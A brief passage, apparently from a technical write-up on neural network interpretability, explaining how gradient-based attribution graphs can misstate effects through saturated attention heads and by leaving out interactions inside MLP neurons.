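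They also drew attribution graphs between the pieces, using gradients for the edges. The gradients can underestimate an effect that passes through an attention head already focused almost entirely on one token. The graphs also leave out how pieces interact inside the MLPs' nonlinear neurons, so even a graph with a node for every step can show the wrong effect of one step on the next.
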